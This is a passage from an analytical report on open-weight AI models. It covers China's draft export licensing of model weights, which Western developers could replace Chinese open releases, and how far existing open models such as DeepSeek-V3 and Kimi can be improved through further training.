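One reason to expect closure is that the licence makes it possible. Officials discussed limits on advanced models with the companies, then wrote a rule that names model weights and covers nearly every model that could become the leading open one. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that the government increasingly sees the hacking abilities of Chinese models as "strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls". China also has more to lose by giving its models away as they catch up with American ones.

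But the draft would be an odd one for a government that had already decided to end open releases. The ministry specifically included open-source releases in the automatic licence when it could have left them out. If 玉渊谭天 is right, it also let DeepSeek and MiniMax proceed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model the day after the consultation ended, but the draft gave it little reason to do so, and its past behaviour is enough to explain the choice.

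ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models as mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Under the draft, companies would need permission to give foreigners the secrets that an open-weight release usually leaves out, such as source code and training methods.

The draft rules would also make Chinese AI companies harder for foreigners to buy. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under the rules, a sale like that would need an export licence. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* defends the draft on similar grounds, arguing that American investors have pushed Chinese start-ups to move abroad with their technology. It mentions an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team to the United States.

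This explanation fits the exceptions well, because a government worried about secrets and takeovers has little reason to block a release that the company wants to make. The explanation fits the licence for weights less well, since a government that cared only about secrets could have exempted open releases. The ministry instead made the licence automatic, which keeps in place a procedure that it could later make stricter.

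The draft may therefore also give the government leverage it could use later. ChinaTalk describes the existing catalogue as a list of things other countries need from China and the government can use in disputes. The registration system will show officials who exports what before they settle the final rules. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it has already thought about treating countries differently.

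Withholding open weights would be a poor way for China to put pressure on the United States, however. China can withhold rare earths from one country and sell them to another, but anyone can copy a model once a company posts it online. To keep a model from the United States, the government would have to stop its release for everyone, including the countries it wants to help. The pressure would also build slowly, because people can keep the models they already have.

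Protection of trade secrets explains most of the draft, and the possibility of later pressure explains why open releases need a licence. Neither reason requires the government to stop releases soon. Before the draft appeared, Webster pointed out that officials could already limit open models but hadn't. The licence would make this easier, since officials could delay applications one at a time without announcing a ban.

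Under a strict policy, outsiders would still get some Chinese models, but late. The ranking condition applies at the time of export, so developers could publish a model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters once it dropped out of the top ten on every measure the ministry uses. The ministry also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. The largest models might not be available to outsiders until the ministry raised the size limit.

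If the ministry refused licences for the strongest models, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to stop releasing them at the same time, even if each wanted to continue. The first test of whether it would refuse may come when one of them applies to release a model well above 2 trillion parameters under the final rules. Alibaba has announced the largest plans, but after Qwen4-Max it may not apply for a licence.

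## Who else could release strong models if Chinese developers stopped?

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, open models would probably keep improving from a somewhat lower level, because Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and several start-ups already publish large models. It is less certain how long these companies would keep publishing their best work. Most of them give models away to sell something else, and they make those models good partly because Chinese competition forces them to.

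### How far behind the Chinese models are they?

On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index used in the first half of 2026, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by 9 points at the start of the year, 15 at the end of April and 6 in June. A few releases caused these swings. Three Chinese models scoring 52 to 54 came out in a single week in April, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra then closed much of the gap.

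On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced most of the tests. The new version gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tests whose questions or answers are private make up 60% of the score, so developers can't easily train for them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which was 12 points behind the closed leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On the previous version, the best open model was only 3 points behind. Some of the increase in the gap may reflect earlier tuning for public tests, but the new tests also put more weight on long practical tasks, where closed models may be better.

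Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights by 4 November, according to 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The best models already available to download were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both scoring 32. Any non-Chinese open model that Artificial Analysis had tested was therefore at least 14 points behind Kimi, a larger gap than the one between Kimi and Claude. The difference was clearest on a set of scientific research tasks, of which Kimi completed 34%, the best downloadable model 13%, and most open models less than 10%.

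Mistral Large 4 and Ergo came out after that ranking. In Raschka's December figures, from the separate Progress Index, Ergo was closer to Kimi than Kimi was to the leading closed model.

The table gives the most recent comparison for each candidate. Scores from different tests can't be compared, and a dash means no comparable score or announced plan was found.

| Developer | Open model | Test | Score | Chinese model on the same test | Next release |
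|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | Progress Index, December | 323 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | – |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSWE, run by Amazon | 67.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 77.9 | – |
| Reflection AI | Beam | DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.2 | Successor in training |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Intelligence Index, June | 48 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | Nemotron 4 Super, early 2027 |
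| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Intelligence Index, spring | 39 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | – |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Intelligence Index, June | 33 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | – |
| Mistral | Large 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | – | – | – | – |

### Nvidia

Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has made the clearest commitment to further releases. It announced in December that Nemotron 4 Super would come out in early 2027 as the first of a new family of open models. A larger version, Ultra, and a smaller one, Lightning, will follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Nvidia says Super generates text five times faster than other models in its class, but nobody outside the project can check this yet. Ultra is more likely than Super to challenge the best Chinese model, so early 2027 may be too soon to expect a replacement for Kimi.

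Nvidia also supports many of the other candidates. It has invested in Reflection and agreed to supply Thinking Machines with computing capacity. Mistral and the Korean company NAVER belong to the coalition that contributes data and expertise to Nemotron. Counting these developers separately therefore overstates the number of independent sources of open models outside China. If Nvidia lost interest in open models, several of these projects could suffer at once.

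### Mistral and the start-ups

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October and promised to release the weights on 27 October, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026). Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported that Mistral released them on 29 October, after three weeks of further training had improved the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, fewer than half as many as China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted during the preview that Mistral hadn't yet named a licence, though the previous model had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

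Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Two days before its release, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any open model on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. Artificial Analysis ran the test before Mistral published the finished model, so the result doesn't disprove Mistral's claim, but Mistral's own results are not enough to establish it.

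Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, has more money. It has raised about $4.7 billion and signed contracts worth over $7 billion for computing capacity until 2029, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). It announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October and promised to release the weights under Apache 2.0 that month. It is unclear whether it released them on time, but it was already training a successor.

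Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. Reflection trained it by reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $35 million, less than 1% of the money Reflection has raised. Reflection can probably afford to train a better model, since the run cost so little of what it has raised and the company said Beam was still improving when the run ended.

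By Reflection's figures, Beam roughly matches GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, but falls well short of newer Chinese models. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that on a test of command-line work, Beam scored 80.1, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6.

Reflection also says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computation GLM-5.2 needs for an answer. It estimated this computation by doubling the number of active parameters and multiplying by the average number of tokens in an answer. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, about 1.7 times as many as Beam, so the rest of the difference must come from Beam's shorter answers. The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt, which can be large when a model works through a whole codebase.

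Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a model called Inkling in July. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommended it as a starting point for customisation.

Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. By the same rule, Beam took about a third as much as V4-Pro. At least one American start-up can already match the pretraining compute of a leading Chinese open model. It probably lacks experience and good post-training, though better chips and more money would help with both.

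### Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI could almost certainly publish a better model than Kimi K3.1 Pro tomorrow, because they already sell access to such models. They have chosen to publish weaker ones. When Gemma 4 31B came out in April, it scored 18 points below Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis judged it the best American open model but less capable than DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also scored below o3 and o4-mini, two closed models that OpenAI already sold.

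Caution about misuse is one possible reason for OpenAI's open models to trail its closed ones. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, to see what a malicious user might achieve with the weights. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI has since rated newer models as riskier, so if it keeps holding open models to a similar standard, they will stay below its best closed ones in those fields.

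A less sinister explanation is that both companies designed these models to be small enough to run on very little hardware. gpt-oss-120b was the best model that could run on a single data-centre chip of its day. These models are better replacements for Alibaba's popular small models than for Kimi. If only Alibaba stopped, Google and OpenAI might fill much of the gap without changing their policies.

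Neither company has shown that it intends to publish its best work. As of November 2026, every entry on OpenAI's release page since September was a closed product.

### Non-profits and national projects

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes more about its models than any of these companies. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the training data and code. The largest version has only 32 billion parameters, so it is no substitute for a leading Chinese model, but other developers could follow the same method with more hardware. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million in 2025 for work on open models, about 3% of what Reflection has raised.

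Governments elsewhere also pay for models, usually because they don't want to rely on foreign ones. South Korea started a national programme in 2025, and SK Telecom, a participant, has published a 519-billion-parameter model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published the 180-billion-parameter Falcon in 2023 but has mostly released small models since. None of the models Artificial Analysis singled out in October came from Korea, Japan or the Gulf. Artificial Analysis mainly discussed the leaders, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the field, but none of these countries looks ready to replace Moonshot soon.

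### Who pays for a free model, and would they keep paying?

Nvidia benefits whenever somebody runs an open model, including a Chinese one, on its chips. Google and Amazon can run closed models on chips they design themselves, so Nvidia has good reason to prefer a market in which thousands of companies run models themselves. If no new Chinese models appeared, some of their users would go back to renting closed models, which would give Nvidia a stronger reason to publish good models itself.

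Other companies sell services around the model. Thinking Machines plans to earn money from Tinker, its platform for customising models, rather than directly from Inkling, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*. Amazon rents out computers, and its licence for Ergo makes it harder for other large hosts to compete. Amazon can also offer Chinese models on its cloud without having to train them. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, both companies would benefit more from having their own, but they wouldn't have to publish the weights. Thinking Machines could offer a new model only through Tinker, and its customers would have fewer alternatives.

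A company can also publish a model to reduce what a competitor can charge. While Chinese models do this, an American company that wants lower prices doesn't need to release its own. If the Chinese models disappeared, a good open model from Reflection, for example, would hurt Reflection's closed competitors more. Reflection would then have a stronger motive to release one, at least until it had an expensive product of its own to protect.

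Competition with China is one motive for American companies to release open models. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* presents Beam as a response to cheaper models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, and Nvidia says its open models will "advance U.S. technology leadership". If Chinese developers stopped, this reason to spend money on open models would weaken. It might grow stronger for the first few months, though, while companies that had relied on Chinese models looked for replacements.

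New developers also publish models to attract customers and staff. The best open model tends to attract far more users than the runner-up. If Chinese developers stopped, a company could lead with a much weaker model than it needs today. This would encourage more companies to publish, but they would have less reason to publish something as good as Kimi. Amazon, for instance, could stay ahead with modest updates to Ergo until another non-Chinese developer caught up.

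Public funding would probably increase, because governments that had been content for their companies to build on Qwen would need another source of models. Public programmes are slow and have had much less money than private ones, so they are more likely to help smaller countries keep usable models than to produce the world's best.

Some demand for open models has nothing to do with China. The Indian Express attributes part of the growing American interest to the White House's sudden restrictions on new closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers who saw a closed model become unavailable have a reason to want an open one, which they can keep. They would still want one if Chinese developers stopped releasing them, but they would have fewer sources.

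Most reasons for publishing a model would therefore still hold if Chinese developers stopped, and several would get stronger. The reasons for publishing a company's *best* model are less secure. Meta and Alibaba both became more selective about what they released once they had models worth selling, and Reflection's investors will eventually want a return on their $4.7 billion.

### What American developers take from Chinese models

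A Chinese exit could also slow the remaining developers. Inkling's design largely follows DeepSeek V3, and Thinking Machines began post-training with examples written by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026). The company then did most of the post-training by reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

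Thinking Machines would keep these benefits, since it already knows the design and anyone can still run Kimi K2.5. It also said its next model would use only its own post-training data. But it would lose the improvements in future Chinese models, which developers with less money would find harder to replace. Inkling's benchmark scores can't show how large this effect would be, because nobody outside the company knows how good the model would have been without Chinese help.

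### Are the others catching up?

Western developers say they are catching up quickly. Reflection claims Beam is close to Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max on coding, and Mistral and Meta both claim to have matched or beaten Chinese models on some tests. Critics such as the Manhattan Institute say American releases are too irregular to rely on, and others say companies such as Google and OpenAI deliberately publish weaker models than the ones they sell.

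The critics are right about Google and OpenAI, and about Meta, which published Muse Spark Open only after it had better closed models. They are wrong about Reflection and Mistral, which published or promised the weights of their flagships. Those two are behind because they haven't yet built better models, and more training may help them catch up.

The case that other developers could replace the Chinese ones is stronger than it was in the summer. Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Meta, Mistral and Amazon all published models with more than 500 billion parameters in 2026, and Ergo came close to the best Chinese model on some tests. But Chinese models are improving too. The gap between American and Chinese models was 6 points in June. By October, the best Chinese model led every downloadable American one by at least 14 points on a harder index. Part of the increase comes from the change of index,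 so it doesn't prove that American models fell further behind, but it is hard to see a steady narrowing in these figures.

Regular releases are even less certain than good ones. Still, some developers have done more than the critics' description suggests. Thinking Machines published a second generation of Inkling within months, and Nvidia and Reflection have announced successors. Nvidia has the best combination of money, motive and public plans, but its strongest open model so far was 6 points behind Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot has since replaced twice. Amazon has a better model than Nvidia but has not announced a successor.

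## How far could existing open models be improved after new releases ended?

If Amazon, Nvidia and the others also stopped publishing strong models, trailing actors could still keep training the ones already online. DeepSeek improved a single base model for a year, and Anysphere turned another developer's model into a coding tool that competes with the best closed ones. Both made large gains in reasoning and coding but small gains in general knowledge. Anysphere reports using far more computing power for its additional training than it took to train the original model.

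### Deleted models stay available

In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had named it the most popular model for making explicit images, and one of them wanted developers to withdraw models trained on a dataset that had included child abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway said only that it was retiring models it no longer maintained.

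By 7 September, a community account with one member had a copy on the same site. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy, a figure that normally covers the previous month. A company that had only changed its business strategy would have even less chance of getting its weights back. Trillion-parameter models are harder to share, but at one byte per parameter they still fit on one large hard drive.

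### What goes out of date

A model's knowledge of the world ends with its training data, but search tools make up for much of this. DeepSeek reports that its R1-0528 model correctly answered 27.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA from memory, and 92.3% when it could search the web. Search probably works less well when a user needs broad background knowledge, because the model needs some knowledge of the subject to choose what to search for.

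Old models' training data also doesn't cover new programming libraries or later changes to existing ones. The models can use documentation included in the prompt, but this takes time and uses up room there. Developers can instead pretrain a model further on newer code, as Anysphere did.

New chips can cause trouble too, because they often work fastest with number formats that are newer than the model. DeepSeek switched formats when it trained V3.1 so that the model would be compatible with newer formats. Anysphere wrote much of the software it used to train Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's B300 chips. Hosting companies will presumably adapt popular models to new chips, but owners of obscure models may have to do it themselves.

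Products built on old models would keep running but fall behind, as the investment firm Sequoia argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. How quickly they fell behind would depend on how much their owners could improve the models.

### A year of improvements to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published V3 and its base model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as the best open model at the time and competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

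DeepSeek then built at least six more models on the same base. The table gives their scores when they could reason at length before answering. AIME is a maths competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from many fields, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | What DeepSeek added | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | HLE | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
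|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 63.5 | 84.0 |
| R1-0528, May | More post-training | 87.5 | 81.0 | 17.7 | 73.3 | 85.0 |
| V3.1, August | 839 billion tokens of pretraining, new post-training | 88.4 | 80.1 | 15.9 | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| V3.1-Terminus, September | Fixes and more work on agents | 88.4 | 80.7 | 21.7 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| V3.2-Exp, September | 946 billion tokens of pretraining, cheaper design | 89.3 | 79.9 | 19.8 | 74.1 | 85.0 |
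| V3.2, December | Much more reinforcement learning | 93.1 | 82.4 | 25.1 | 83.3 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek ran all these tests itself. The AIME 2025 questions became public in February 2025, so the later models may have seen them in training. The LiveCodeBench questions used for V3.2 also cover a slightly shorter period than those used for the earlier models.

R1-0528 shows how much post-training alone can improve a model. Its AIME score rose by 17.5 points and its HLE score doubled, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* attributes to more computing power and better post-training methods. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, which raised token use per AIME question from 12,000 to about 23,000, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*. Users therefore had to pay for nearly twice as much text. The model didn't get better at recalling facts,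 and its SimpleQA score without search fell from 30.1 to 27.8.

V3.1 brought almost no improvement on these tests, even though DeepSeek had pretrained the base on another 839 billion tokens. DeepSeek had chosen long documents to help the model handle longer texts, an ability these tests barely measure. The result is therefore little evidence of how much new knowledge would have helped.

DeepSeek's V3.1 got much better at practical work. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs, it scored 66.0 without long reasoning, up from 45.4 for V3-0324, a March version of V3. DeepSeek credits post-training for the improvement in such tasks.

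**V3.2-Exp** comes closest to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek matched its training set-up to that of V3.1-Terminus so that the main difference would be a way of processing long texts with less computation. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek added a small indexer that quickly scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 most relevant to the main part of the model. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, the main part therefore compares each new token with about one in 63 of the earlier tokens.

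DeepSeek first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, then trained everything together on another 944 billion. This extra pretraining on similar text barely changed the model's scores but made it cheaper to run. Developers can therefore change part of an old model's design without training a new one from scratch, which matters if they have to keep using it for years.

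### What finally moved the scores

GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores hardly changed from May to September 2025, but V3.2 then gained nine points on LiveCodeBench and about five on HLE in roughly two months. The earlier plateau could reasonably have been mistaken for the limit of the V3 base.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning. By then, post-training used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining had. If that means 10% of V3's GPU-hours, it is about 280,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $560,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek uses in its cost estimates. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but many companies could afford several times as much.

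DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train several specialists from the same base model, each for a field such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model, which performed almost as well as they did. After a last round of reinforcement learning, it matched them. Because the specialists came from the same base model, anyone with enough computing power could repeat this without a stronger model after releases stopped.

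The tasks took a lot of work to build. DeepSeek used about 85,000 of them, including nearly 25,000 software problems taken from real projects. An AI agent also invented 1,827 small environments with tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip within a complicated budget. Training on these invented tasks alone improved the model's results on three tests of tool use that it hadn't trained on, while training only on code and search didn't.

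V3.2 also used fewer tokens than R1-0528, about 16,000 per AIME question, so its higher score didn't come from thinking even longer. An experimental version called Speciale, which DeepSeek allowed to use many more tokens, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 roughly matched GPT-5 at reasoning about four months after GPT-5 came out. Its base model, which started level with GPT-4o, had therefore stayed close to the frontier for a year, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

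Knowledge improved much less. Scores on MMLU-Pro rose by only one point across the series, and V3.2 trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by more than 12 points on HLE. DeepSeek acknowledged that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, attributed this to using less total training compute, and said it would fix the problem by pretraining on a larger scale. It released V4-Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI's compute estimate for V4-Pro is about three times the amount used to pretrain V3, which was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

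DeepSeek also had advantages that most downloaders wouldn't have. It had trained the base model itself, so it still had the original data, the software and the people who knew how it worked.

### What Anysphere added to Kimi K2.5

Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. It chose that model after testing how well several base models predicted Anysphere's own code and how much they knew about programming, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

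The company first pretrained Kimi further, mostly on code. To check whether this was worth doing, it had given three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This suggests that the two kinds of training reinforce each other, although three copies of one model are limited evidence.

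Anysphere then trained the model with reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks. The model worked in copies of the Cursor programming environment, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. The reward depended mainly on whether the code worked, but Anysphere also rewarded concise code and penalised bad habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. The training required data centres in several regions and a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers.

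| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Anysphere | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, as reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tested by Anysphere | 58.2 | 75.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Anysphere | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The gain was by far the largest on CursorBench, which Anysphere built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks require more code and have vaguer instructions than those on public tests, so they may well be more realistic. But they also look most like the tasks Composer trained on. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer scored 8.6 points above Anysphere's result for Kimi, but less than one point above Moonshot's result for Kimi. A trailing actor that copied Anysphere should therefore expect a big improvement at its own kind of work and a smaller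 one elsewhere.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, but a later figure for the next version also refers to total computing power. Robinson was answering criticism that the company had hidden Kimi's role, so he had a reason to emphasise Cursor's own contribution.

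If he is right, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power on Kimi as Moonshot had. Pretraining an equally good base itself, had it known how, would then have required only about a third more computing power. Moonshot's release probably helped Anysphere mostly by sparing it the need to gather the data, acquire the know-how and risk a failed run.

Anysphere used the same Kimi weights again for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that 85% of the total computing power now went into Cursor's own training, nearly six times what the base had taken. This time there is some independent evidence. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a hard set of software problems. The old base therefore still had room for improvement in March, at least in coding.

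### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, so a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from it. Some researchers suspect that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If they are right, the training can improve each published base model only up to a limit, and outsiders could not get past that limit if new releases stopped.

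Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
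| Before training, 100 attempts | almost 100% | 87% | 93% |
| After training, 100 attempts | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks each question once. But training has also narrowed what it can do, which is visible only in scores that allow many attempts at each question.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this. It compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

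With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the researchers checked the model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had answered 25 very hard questions correctly at least once, and it had also produced valid reasoning for 24 of them. The result on code is even harder to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

The finding applies to the training methods of early 2025, tested mostly on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues thought that longer training, or training on tasks with many steps, might get past the limit. They also found that distillation from a stronger model can add new kinds of reasoning.

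Nvidia researchers soon reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the right sequence of training problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

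Composer 2, a much larger model, provides evidence for the same side. Anysphere found that both the average score and the best of several attempts rose throughout training on tasks it had kept out of that training. The training was long and used tasks with many steps, as Yue and colleagues had recommended. This doesn't settle the matter, because in their experiments the untrained model often outscored the trained one only after a very large number of attempts.

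The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A model can't learn from a problem it never solves, but mastering easier problems may let it occasionally solve harder ones, which it can then learn from. DeepSeek selected its invented tasks on this basis, keeping only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead made harder problems by combining existing ones. Moving from single maths problems to pairs raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME by 9.7 points, and adding a third problem raised the average across all the tests by a further two points. These results suggest that training on harder problems can raise the ceiling, but by less each time.

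Better reliability would be valuable to most users even if the pessimists were right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes about 82% of such jobs, even though it may not have learned to do anything new at any single step.

### Some bases respond better than others

The same training can work much better on one model than on another of the same size. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) reports training a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen ended up solving about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

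Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its work and go back when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did. Researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, and it then caught up with Qwen when given the same reinforcement learning. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama had mainly lacked the habits.

This evidence comes from one game and two small models, but it suggests that benchmark scores at release may be a poor guide to which model will improve most over the following years. If releases stopped, developers would therefore want to test several models. Some apparently fixed limits in a base model may also be easy to fix.

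### How much is left in today's models?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and giving it tools. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some from more than a twentyfold increase, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

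Those numbers overstate the improvement possible if releases stopped now. The gains apply to particular benchmarks and don't simply multiply when developers combine methods. Developers have already used most of these methods in the models they publish. The cases in this report suggest that further improvement has become much more expensive.

| Model | Added compute, relative to training the base | What it brought |
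|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 2023 | 0.03% | Following simple instructions |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | More than 10%, for post-training alone | Reasoning close to GPT-5's |
| Composer 2, 2026 | About 300% | Coding close to the best closed models |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | About 570% | Third place on an index of coding agents |

The rows measure different gains on different bases, so they can't give a rate of return. They suggest the very cheap improvements came first.

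V3 was also an unusually good starting point. When DeepSeek published it, developers had only begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so most of the gains from that method were still to come. Models published in late 2026 have already had a great deal of this training. A team that started from Kimi K3.1 Pro now would probably gain less in a year than DeepSeek did in 2025, unless somebody invented a better method.

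Composer is a more encouraging example, because Anysphere raised Kimi K2.5's score on CursorBench by 25 points even though the model had already had extensive post-training. The most room for improvement seems to be in narrow specialisation. A company that wants a model for insurance claims or chip design could probably keep improving an old one for years if it has many realistic tasks and a reliable way to check the answers. Models are likely to improve more slowly in fields without such checks, like legal strategy or writing.

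General knowledge would be the hardest to catch up on. Further pretraining can add it in principle, but nobody in these cases tried this on a large scale outside programming. DeepSeek, which knew its base model better than anyone, chose to train a bigger one after 16 months. Closed developers would meanwhile apply the same post-training methods to new base models, so old open models could fall further behind even if they kept improving.

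Other trailing actors would benefit only if the improved models were public too. DeepSeek published each version of V3, so anyone could build on it. Anysphere has not released the weights of Composer, the most successful outside improvement of an open model, so Composer has not raised the capability of the best open model.

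## Can distillation from closed models replace new open weights?

After open releases ended, a team could keep improving an old open model by training it on answers from newer closed models, which developers would still sell access to. This kind of distillation can quickly make a good model much better at reasoning and coding. But the team would still need a good model to train, and most closed developers forbid customers to use answers this way. If American accusations are right, the companies distilling on a large scale are Chinese developers with far more money and staff than most trailing actors.

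### How does distillation work?

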